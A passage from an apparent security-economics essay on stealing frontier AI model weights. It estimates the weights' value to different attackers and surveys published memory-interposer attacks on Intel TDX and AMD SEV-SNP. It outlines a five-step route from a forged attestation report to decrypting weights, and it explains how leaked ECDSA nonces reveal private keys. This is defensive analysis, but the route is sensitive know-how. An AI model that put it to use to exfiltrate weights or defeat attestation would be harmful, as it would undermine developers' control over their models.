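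This is a strong reply, and it needs no estimate of V. The history of the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip with a secret design, supports it. Anderson and Kuhn heard from a source they considered reliable that at least one American chip maker reverse-engineered the chip shortly after its launch. But the attacks that discredited Clipper exploited failures in its protocol and did not involve opening the chip.

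The Xbox One may be another case. A 2026 commentary, *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked*, argues that the console went unhacked for so long partly because pirates could get nearly all its games on PC, and because Microsoft let hobbyists run their own software on it for a $19 fee. The commentary is opinion and gives the exploit's name as the hacker's, but its reasoning fits the rule, since people had less reason to attack the chip when they could get most of what they wanted another way.

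The reply is weaker when the weights are very valuable, because the cheapest route may not be the best one. Suppose an attacker could bribe an insider for $2 million with a 0.3 chance of success, or make the ten independent attempts from the example for $15 million with a chance of about 0.65. If the weights are worth $20 million, the bribe has an expected profit of $4 million and the invasive attack an expected loss of $2 million. If they are worth $1 billion, the expected profits are $298 million for the bribe and $636 million for the invasive attack. The invasive attack becomes the better choice when the weights are worth more than about $37 million, because its higher chance of success then outweighs the extra $13 million in cost.

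The attacker can also try both routes. If the bribe fails without alerting the developer, the invasive attack is still worth as much as before. Excluding invasive attacks is therefore justified only if the other route is both cheap and reliable, so a security hardware seller that excludes them has to assume its customers are easy to compromise in another way.

Even if another route is better for the attacker in every way, excluding the invasive attack is excusable only until someone closes that route. Schechter's cost to break is the cost of the cheapest available route. Suppose three equally reliable routes to the weights cost $1 million, $3 million and $15 million, and the last is the invasive attack. Closing the first raises the cost to break to $3 million, and closing the second raises it to $15 million. Further work on software or staff vetting can't raise it any higher, because an attacker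 can still get the plaintext in HBM for $15 million. The exclusion therefore matters more as developers protect everything else better, and as NVIDIA makes progress in encrypting the links between chips.

This is harder to manage because a GPU's memory design stays the same for as long as the GPU is in service, whereas a developer can patch a software flaw in days and change its staff procedures in months. The GPU's designers have to judge which attack routes will be cheapest years after they finish the chip. An attack they reasonably chose to exclude could later become the weakest point in a well-defended data centre, and the owner could correct this only by buying new hardware.

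The cheapest route also depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to get a laboratory near a server. A dishonest data-centre operator already has the hardware on the premises and controls who supervises it, so access costs almost nothing. Confidential computing also closes the operator's usual software routes. Physical attacks can therefore become the operator's best route long before they become anyone else's.

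## What frontier weights are worth, and to whom

Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on V, the value of the weights to the attacker. In the worked example, the same attack made a large profit when V was $1 billion and lost money when V was $20 million. A claim that weights are "worth billions" could refer to the cost of training a replacement, the income the owner expects, the profit a thief could make, or the strategic or destructive value to a state or terrorist group. An attacker cares about profit and strategic value, which are hard to estimate. Training costs and the owner's income are better documented and help set limits on those estimates.

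### The cost of training a replacement

The growth rate of 2.4-fold a year mentioned earlier comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The paper also projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the researchers took 45 models that had ranked in the top ten for training compute at release. They used developers' disclosures or press reports to work out the chips and the length of each run, then added up the hardware's depreciation over the run and the cost of the energy it used.

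Costs have since grown a little more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data to July 2026 and puts the cost of the most expensive run at roughly ten times GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about twofold growth a year for a little over three years, at the bottom of the interval, although developers may have paid for larger runs without disclosing them.

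The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models and the rest on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, based on the accounts the company published that October before selling shares to the public. If a tenth of that went on final runs, as at OpenAI, they cost about $600 million, spread over several models. Replacing a frontier model's weights would therefore cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a developer that already knew how to train the model, and several billion for one that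 had to repeat the research.

This is what the thief saves, but only if the thief would otherwise have trained such a model. The owner doesn't lose this amount, because the owner still has the original. Epoch's method counts only the wear on the chips, not their full purchase price, so a newcomer who had to buy a whole cluster would need much more money at the start.

Epoch points out that a competitor who learns what works could replicate a leading developer's results for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, quoted a training cost of only $5.6 million for its V3 model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that they accuse DeepSeek of extracting from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

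### What the owner earns

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of the year the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. At the third-quarter rate, a model that accounted for 25% of revenue would bring in about $8.5 billion over six months, of which $5.6 billion would remain after all those costs. The 25% share is an assumption, since Anthropic sells several models at once.

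The value of the whole company is a much worse guide to what the weights are worth. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion fully diluted (counting shares that people have a right to but do not yet hold). That value includes $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, the staff, the customers and future models. It can also change when the weights do not, as it did on the first day of trading, when the shares opened a third above the offer price.

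Even the income from one model does not pass to the thief, because the owner keeps selling it and loses only the customers who leave. Many may stay, judging by how much customers still spend on paid models when good alternatives are free. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, whose weights anyone can download, processed more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says customers stay partly because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deeply into their own systems. Stealing the weights would not give a thief that tool or Anthropic's customers.

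### How quickly the value fades

Stealing the weights once ends their secrecy for good, but the thief's commercial advantage doesn't last, because free open models soon catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it, though the best closed model at the time scored well above both.

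These figures could be too low because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put it nearer eight months. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

The four-month lag is how long a free substitute takes to arrive, not how fast the weights lose value. If, for illustration, the value halved every four months, weights worth $800 million to a rival when new would be worth $400 million after four months and $100 million after twelve. A thief who took a year to extract them would have one eighth of the original value left.

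Prices have fallen at about that rate. According to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak, the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, halving roughly every four months. PitchBook's analysts are less pessimistic for the owner of the weights and estimate that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months.

| Assumed half-life | Value left after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
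|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 6 months | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 12 months | 79% | 63% | 50% |

Anthropic's sales suggest an even faster decline. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If a model's revenue falls exponentially with age, that share implies a half-life of under 2.6 months. But much of the fall comes from Anthropic moving its customers to newer models, so a thief with only the old one might keep using it for longer.

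The weights start to lose value when the developer finishes the model, which may be long after the attacker begins work. An attacker can buy GPUs of the same design and spend a year developing a method on them. If using that method on a newly deployed model takes one month, and the weights' value halves every four months, 84 per cent of the value is left. If the developer releases a new model every four months on the same GPU design, two years of access would give the attacker six sets of weights, each almost new. Fast obsolescence therefore protects the owner mainly against attackers who need a long time with the target itself.

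### What a thief could earn

The most obvious commercial user of stolen weights is an AI company in a country where the owner would struggle to sue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A tenth of that total is an average of about $300 million a year for each of the six firms. The 2026 figure must be higher. If OpenAI's third-quarter revenue equalled Anthropic's, the same calculation gives about $2.3 billion a year each.

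Suppose stolen weights doubled the revenue of one such firm, and serving the extra customers cost 15 per cent of the new revenue, as at Anthropic. The firm would gain about $80 million over four months at the 2025 revenue level, or about $1.9 billion over a full year at the 2026 level. The doubling is a guess, probably a generous one, because the thief faces several costs and limits.

One requirement for a business using stolen weights is enough chips to run many copies of the model. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a thief who served a hundredth as many customers at the same efficiency would have spent about $24 million. A dishonest cloud operator already has the machines, while a firm that is short of chips would have to take them away from its own products.

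A thief would also need know-how. Stolen weights do not include the software that serves them quickly. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, so the stolen copy may suit hardware that the thief lacks. The weights also do not include the methods for training the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that some of the industry's secrets are a few lines of code worth $100 million, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. To stay at the frontier, a thief would need those secrets too, or would have to keep stealing.

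The law also narrows the market. A company that openly sold a stolen model would risk lawsuits and sanctions in the owner's main markets, and large customers would probably avoid it. The company could instead sell the model at home under another name, use it privately, or train its own model on the stolen one's answers to disguise the source, but each option earns less than selling it openly. A thief who wants to resell the weights must also find a buyer who believes they are genuine and doesn't expect the thief to sell them to everyone else.

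Criminals might try ransom instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, who stole company data and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid. A thief with no use for a model could still profit by threatening to publish its weights, because publication would hurt the owner. But the owner could not check that the thief had deleted every copy, and might prefer to wait until its next model made the stolen one less important. It is hard to say how much an AI developer would pay.

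### Imitation through the public interface

A rival can get part of a model's ability without the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains a weaker model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid competitors from doing it.

The agencies' advisory dates the Chinese campaigns against American models to late 2024 or earlier, and names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that Alibaba and MiniMax both distilled Claude models in late 2025. Most of the published counts come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms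 of stealing their data* reports that, in the same month, OpenAI complained to a US House committee that Chinese firms were using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions.

Later campaigns were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic in September attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The periods overlap, so the two totals may count some of the same exchanges.

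Anthropic can count the exchanges reliably from its own records, but linking an account to a company is harder, and Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses. The agencies are a second source, but they have a political interest and made at least one chronological error. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August.

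The size of the imitators' gains is also uncertain. The agencies conclude that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company cannot quantify them precisely. He says advanced chips still matter a great deal.

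Distillation costs much less than training. At an assumed ten cents an exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million, though long programming tasks could cost many times more. A rival that can distill a model will pay for its stolen weights only what they add beyond distillation. If a new model is worth $400 million to the rival and distillation captures half of that for $15 million, the weights add $215 million: the $200 million that distillation doesn't capture plus the $15 million the rival no longer has to spend on it.

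Rivals kept returning to these campaigns after Anthropic had cut them off, which also shows how much they want the models. The agencies now recommend that American companies detect distillation and subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators. If that works, weights will become more valuable to a thief, because distillation, the cheap substitute, will produce worse models. Distillation doesn't work on a model that its developer uses only internally.

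### Strategic and destructive value

A state may want weights for purposes that have no market price. One way to estimate their value to the state is to calculate what it would cost to make the same progress through research and development. Epoch reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of that went to research and development, as in the first half of the year, four months of such work cost about $9 billion. This overestimates the cost of catching up, since followers pay less than leaders, but it could still underestimate what a state would pay during a war or an arms race.

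Anthropic's report on misuse gives some idea of the weights' intelligence value. A group of suspected Russian state spies used Claude in operations that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Anthropic found and disrupted the operation. With stolen weights, the spies could have removed the model's safeguards and worked on their own machines, where Anthropic could not have seen them. But ordinary accounts had already given them much of the benefit, so stealing the weights would have been worth only what it added. It would add more for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards and which Anthropic did not find in any of the cyber operations it described.

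A state could also study the weights of a model that an adversary's armed forces use, looking for inputs that make it fail. Fox News mentions reports that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

For a terrorist group, the value of the weights would lie in the destruction they could help cause. Anthropic tells investors that people could misuse AI to conduct cyberattacks or design biological weapons, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. In 2025 the company committed to strengthening its security before releasing any model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. A cyber or biological attack could do damage worth far more than the weights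 ever earned. But that damage wouldn't give the group money to fund a physical attack to get the weights, so a high cost would stop terrorists who can't afford it, even if they thought the destruction was worth the expense.

A model's dangerous capabilities outlast its commercial lead. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so when better models exist. But a stolen copy loses its value to a terrorist once an open model that gives the same help can be downloaded for free, even though the danger is then greater. Cyber capabilities also become somewhat less useful as defenders fix the flaws that a model can find. A stolen copy would keep its value longest if developers or governments stopped the release of open models with the same dangerous ability.

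### A range for each type of attacker

The ranges below are estimates derived from the reported figures above and the stated assumptions. They are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

| Attacker | Derived value of one set of weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Individual thief | Near zero without a buyer; otherwise as for a criminal group | An account gives the use of the model for far less |
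| Criminal group | $4 million to $200 million | Resale at an assumed tenth of the gain to a rival company; no ransom |
| Terrorist group | Up to its available funds, here assumed to be at most $10 million | Ability to pay, not the harm it could cause |
| Rival AI company | $40 million to $2 billion | From one eighth of a $300 million training run to a year of doubled revenue |
| Leading state | $40 million to $9 billion, or more in a conflict | From the gain to one of its companies to four months of frontier research |

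The lower figure for a rival company assumes that the weights are a year old and lose half their value every four months. Distillation could reduce it further. The criminal group's range is the least certain, because it depends on an assumed discount and on finding a buyer. A group commissioned by a state would know its price in advance, and could earn much more than one that stole the weights first and then looked for customers.

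All these figures are for a single set of weights, and a reusable method could bring in several.

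## Laboratory attacks on server memory

Between 2024 and 2026, several academic teams attacked servers through the memory modules next to the CPU, without opening any chips, and published what their equipment cost. These attacks matter for weights on a GPU because the confidential virtual machine that the GPU relies on uses that memory.

### Two addresses for the same memory

In 2024, researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham published an attack called BadRAM. Every memory module carries a small chip that records the module's size, and the processor reads this record during startup. The researchers altered the record so that the module appeared larger than it was. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory, and an attacker could use the second to bypass the processor's access checks. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs $10 and that the attack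 fully compromised attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP.

AMD accepted this as a vulnerability. Its *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates it as medium severity, at 5.3 on the industry's ten-point scale. It also explains that an attacker with full control of the operating system may not need physical access if the server's memory module does not comply with the standard. According to University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*, the discovery led to changes to AMD processors worldwide.

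In 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham got around the fix with what they called "a simple, $50 interposer" for DDR4, the generation of memory before DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025). The fix checks for duplicate addresses at startup, but the interposer behaves normally until startup is over and only then redirects addresses. The attack, called Battering RAM, requires access to the motherboard and a privileged position on the host. On Intel processors, it gave the researchers what Intel calls arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects, and it also worked against SEV-SNP.

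Intel and AMD placed Battering RAM outside their threat models. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness, and they published everything needed to build the attack device. KU Leuven describes the access the attack requires as "limited".

### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Battering RAM changes what the processor reads from memory. Another group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that recording memory traffic can be enough for an attack, because Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic. The same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

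This reveals little about most data, because the encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes and a block can hold 2^128 different values, far too many to list. But the attacker learns a great deal when a secret determines which of a few known values a program reads.

Software for digital signatures often uses secret bits to choose which table entry to read. To sign a message with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the processor picks a fresh secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program first prepares a small table of multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, looking up one entry for each group of bits. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of all 16 entries can match each lookup to an entry, learning four bits of k each time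 and all of k after 64 matches.

The private key follows by arithmetic. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + rd) / k

Here h is a fingerprint of the message, d is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The attacker can see h, r and s, so knowing k for a single signature is enough to solve for d = (sk − h) / r. Programmers usually write signing code to take the same time whatever the secret is, but this does not hide which ciphertexts cross the bus.

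The group first used the method in an attack called WireTap, on SGX servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers spent under $1,000 on hardware and needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key. Intel's verification software accepted the reports they forged with the key. They then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps user data private, and received the secret seed that the network gives only to trusted machines.

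Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption gave a different result on every write. But it could protect at most 512 megabytes, and server TEEs have to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

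### TEE.fail

WireTap broke an older technology on older memory. In October 2025, the same group followed it with TEE.fail, which works on DDR5 and therefore on Intel's TDX. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's notice (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

The TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000. The researchers built the interposer with tweezers and soldering irons, using parts from second-hand marketplaces, and paired it with an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call vastly overestimated. They take that figure from the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, in which Lee, Jung and colleagues used a memory interposer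 to study which addresses a protected program visits. The two set-ups are not equivalent, because TEE.fail's old instruments worked only after the researchers slowed the memory down. Even so, the estimate fell by a factor of 170 in about five years, once researchers looked for the cheapest equipment that would work.

The equipment is of little use without control of the host's operating system. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, before TDX will start, and the device can watch only one channel. The researchers therefore modified the operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel and to control the pace of the protected program. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, also lists a compromised operating system kernel among the requirements. He quotes an account that puts the attack at three minutes, which cannot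 include the time needed to build the device or learn to use it.

With this set-up, the researchers extracted an Intel server's provisioning certification key. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the key certifies the keys that sign the machine's attestation reports. Anyone who holds it can sign a report that describes any software, on any CPU, without a TEE. The server had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation service gives, so a customer who required fully patched machines would still have accepted a forged report.

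The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone reading the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, as it ran inside a protected virtual machine. That key belonged to the program, and they do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, so their route to false attestation applies to Intel.

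The researchers took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's GPU or extracting its identity key. This worked because the link between a GPU's report and a particular server depends on the software in the confidential virtual machine. A remote party trusts that software to pass on the report of the GPU it is actually using, and trusts the software because of the CPU's report. An attacker who can falsify the CPU's report can therefore use a genuine report from a GPU anywhere.

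The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs inside TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use to run and annotate code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

An attacker may be able to steal secrets without the attestation key. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues used the interposer to take a private key directly from a Secret Network program, then used that key to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share. Better protecting only Intel's attestation software would therefore not stop the attack, because an attacker can record the memory traffic of any other program that handles secrets.

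### From a forged report to the weights

A developer's key server has the same job as the network that gave WireTap's authors its seed. It checks a report and then sends a secret. If the server releases the decryption key for the weights to any machine with valid attestation, a thief could proceed as follows:

1. Extract an attestation key from a genuine Intel server.
2. Use it to sign a report stating that an unprotected machine is running the developer's approved software inside TDX.
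3. Present a genuine GPU report from another computer.
4. Receive the decryption key from the developer's key server.
5. Decrypt a copy of the weights file.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the first three steps, but used other software in place of a developer's serving system. The fourth step is an inference, and the WireTap test is its nearest precedent. The fifth needs only ordinary decryption, but the thief must have a copy of the encrypted file. No one in these experiments took frontier weights or tried to deceive an AI developer's key server.

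If the inference holds, the thief never has to open the HBM, and splitting the model across many GPUs does not raise the cost. The thief also chooses which server to attack in the first step, and can buy one. The thief's own workshop has no guards or cameras, and nobody there would notice that the memory has slowed down.

A dishonest cloud operator already stores the encrypted file, but an outsider would have to steal it or get the developer's systems to send it. The developer may guard the file less closely than the key, since encryption is supposed to make a stolen copy useless. The thief's machine must also be able to reach the key server, which a developer can keep off the public internet.

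An attacker can also misuse a genuine report without forging keys. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. In a diversion attack, a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A key server that relied on the same protocol might send the key for the weights to the wrong machine, although the researchers did not test that case.

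### Lists of known machines

A developer can block the workshop version of the attack, in which the thief uses a key from their own server, by accepting attestation reports only from machines it knows. Chuang and colleagues recommend letting users list individual CPUs in physically secure places and refuse secrets to all others. Intel's provisioning certification key identifies one machine, so the thief's key would fail the check. WireTap had already advised networks not to let arbitrary parties add trusted machines.

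This seriously limits the result. The blockchain networks in these experiments were vulnerable largely because they admit any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is. A frontier developer rents or owns a known set of servers and has no reason to admit anyone else's. Keeping a list of those servers takes some work, because cloud providers replace and reassign hardware, but it costs very little compared with the value of the weights. With the list in place, a thief has to attack a machine inside a data centre and can't simply use a server they bought.

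TEE.fail is awkward to use covertly because someone might notice its bulky instruments or the slower memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with an interposer, a small board that runs at DDR5's full speed and that an attacker can install in minutes. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first active interposer to work on DDR5. An active interposer interferes with the memory traffic.

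DDRop exploits a missing guarantee called freshness. A server processor can decrypt what it reads from memory, but cannot tell whether it is the latest value written there. The interposer makes selected writes disappear without the processor noticing, and the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. On TDX, the researchers used this to replace the entries that control which memory a virtual machine can reach. That led to two results:

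- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and then restored the original data, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote the record of the software it had started with. The processor then signed a valid report for the false record.

Intel's optional integrity mode stops the first of these but not the second. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies again consider the attack outside their threat models.

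Both results affect the security of the weights, although the researchers did not test a GPU. An attacker who can copy the memory of the developer's virtual machine while it loads the weights should be able to take the weights or the session keys for the GPU link, even if the machine is correctly attested. The forged record is more troublesome for a developer that keeps a list of CPUs, because the signature comes from a CPU on the list. The false virtual machine could also use the server's own GPU, so the attacker would not need a GPU report from elsewhere.

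A list of known machines therefore stops a thief who uses a server they bought, but not someone who can open a listed machine and also controls its software. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the operating system and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. They suggest that access could come through data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery, or legal compulsion. An outsider would have to break into the data centre and separately compromise the host, and either step could fail, whereas an operator already has physical access and control of the software.

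Operators of AMD servers have sometimes been able to attack them without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich, disclosed in April 2026, in which a malicious host forges attestation reports and reads protected memory using only software. The researchers report that it works every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same by another method. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive their attestation keys, also without hardware. AMD has issued firmware updates against Fabricked, but no such fix is available for the interposer attacks.

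### Equipment cost and operation cost

| Attack | Target | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Commercial modules | $10 | Physical, or control of the operating system with some modules | False attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | $50 | Physical, with a privileged position on the host | Read and write access to SGX memory |
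| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical, with control of the operating system | Intel attestation key; a program's signing key on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | Brief physical access, with control of the operating system and BIOS | Victim's memory and forged attestation on TDX |

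These prices cover only the equipment. DDRop's $159 is the cost of parts for one system when the builder orders enough for ten, and De Meulemeester and colleagues state that it excludes research, development and assembly. It also excludes the server. DDRop has nine authors from four institutions, and TEE.fail has six authors.

Chuang and colleagues say that computer hobbyists could mount their attack for under $1,000. A hobbyist could probably build the interposer, but few could have developed the rest of the attack, which required working out how Intel's processors spread data across memory modules, taking precise control of a protected program and recovering a key from the recording. More hobbyists could follow a published method.

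The following figures are assumptions, meant to give a rough idea of the full cost. If an attacker employs three specialists for a year at $300,000 each and spends $100,000 on servers, a GPU and spoiled parts, the method costs $1 million, a thousand times the price of TEE.fail's equipment. Paying an insider $2 million to install the device and provide control of the host would bring the total to $3 million. If the weights are worth $40 million to the thief, the bottom of the range estimated above for a rival AI company, the operation would still be profitable on average with a chance of success above 7.5 per cent, assuming no penalty.

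Publication also reduces the labour needed for later attacks. The DDRop team is releasing its board designs, firmware and attack code, so the next attacker can adapt a working system to a server with GPUs. If the work took three months instead of a year, the specialists would cost $225,000 instead of $900,000. Most of the remaining cost would be the insider, whose price depends on how well the data centre controls who can open its servers.

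## What an invasive attack on a GPU package might cost

Nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts data from the HBM of a working data-centre GPU, or an estimate of what one would cost. This is only weak evidence that the attack is impractical, because few academic groups can afford to destroy GPUs for practice, and intelligence agencies do not publish their methods. The closest figure comes from a forum comment by jonathan h, who estimates that a much smaller job, altering one circuit inside an H100, would probably cost less than $1,000. A fuller estimate has to start from invasive attacks on other chips and adjust for the differences.

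### Attacks on other chips

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a chip-security consultancy, showed how he had read the secrets inside an Infineon security chip. Computer makers used chips from that family as Trusted Platform Modules, which hold a computer's encryption keys. According to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010), he bought the chips in bulk for pennies each and stripped some of them layer by layer to map their circuits. He used a focused ion beam (FIB) workstation, which cuts and deposits material on a chip at microscopic scale, to get past a protective wire mesh on a working chip. He then placed a needle on the data bus in the processor core, where instructions travel unencrypted.

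Tarnovsky spent six months on the project and put its commercial cost at about $200,000. Once he had the technique, he needed six or seven hours per chip. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010), however, gives nine months, and reports that he went through many chips and needles and that electron-microscope time cost $350 an hour. At that rate, seven hours would cost $2,450, about 1 per cent of the cost of developing the attack. Tarnovsky said the work took so long mainly because he had to learn how to do it. A used FIB workstation cost $250,000 at the time, according to Xakep (2010).

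Infineon's response resembles the economic argument for leaving invasive attacks out of scope. According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, the company said it had known such an attack was possible, but that independent tests had found it too difficult to affect many users. Joerg Borchert, an Infineon vice president, called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". He accepted that the data on that computer could be very valuable, but said managing this was not Infineon's task. His defence is reasonable for a chip that protects one laptop, but not for one that holds frontier weights.

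Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware-security researcher at the University of Cambridge, has worked on problems that an attacker on HBM would also face, including having fewer needles than wires. *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* (Skorobogatov, 2018) describes how to make an old smartcard's processor step through its whole memory, record one wire of the data bus at a time, and then align the recordings. An attacker can therefore manage with one needle if the same data keeps crossing the wires. His earlier paper, *How microprobing can attack encrypted memory*, describes extracting the entire encrypted memory of a secure 8-bit microcontroller with as few as eight needles.

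The second problem is opening a package without cutting its power. Skorobogatov tested this on a login token whose memory loses its secret key if the battery is disconnected. He removed the packaging above the chip with the battery still connected, and the token kept working. Engineers had commonly believed this was impossible. He did not read the key, so the experiment shows that a chip can survive being opened while powered, but it does not demonstrate a complete theft.

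All of these chips were far simpler than a GPU. Skorobogatov's smartcard had two layers of metal wiring, and its smallest features measured 800 nanometres. Tarnovsky (2010) told his audience to expect features under 220 nanometres and four or more metal layers. His $200,000 figure is therefore closer to a minimum for a GPU than to a typical cost.

### Why an attack score is not a price

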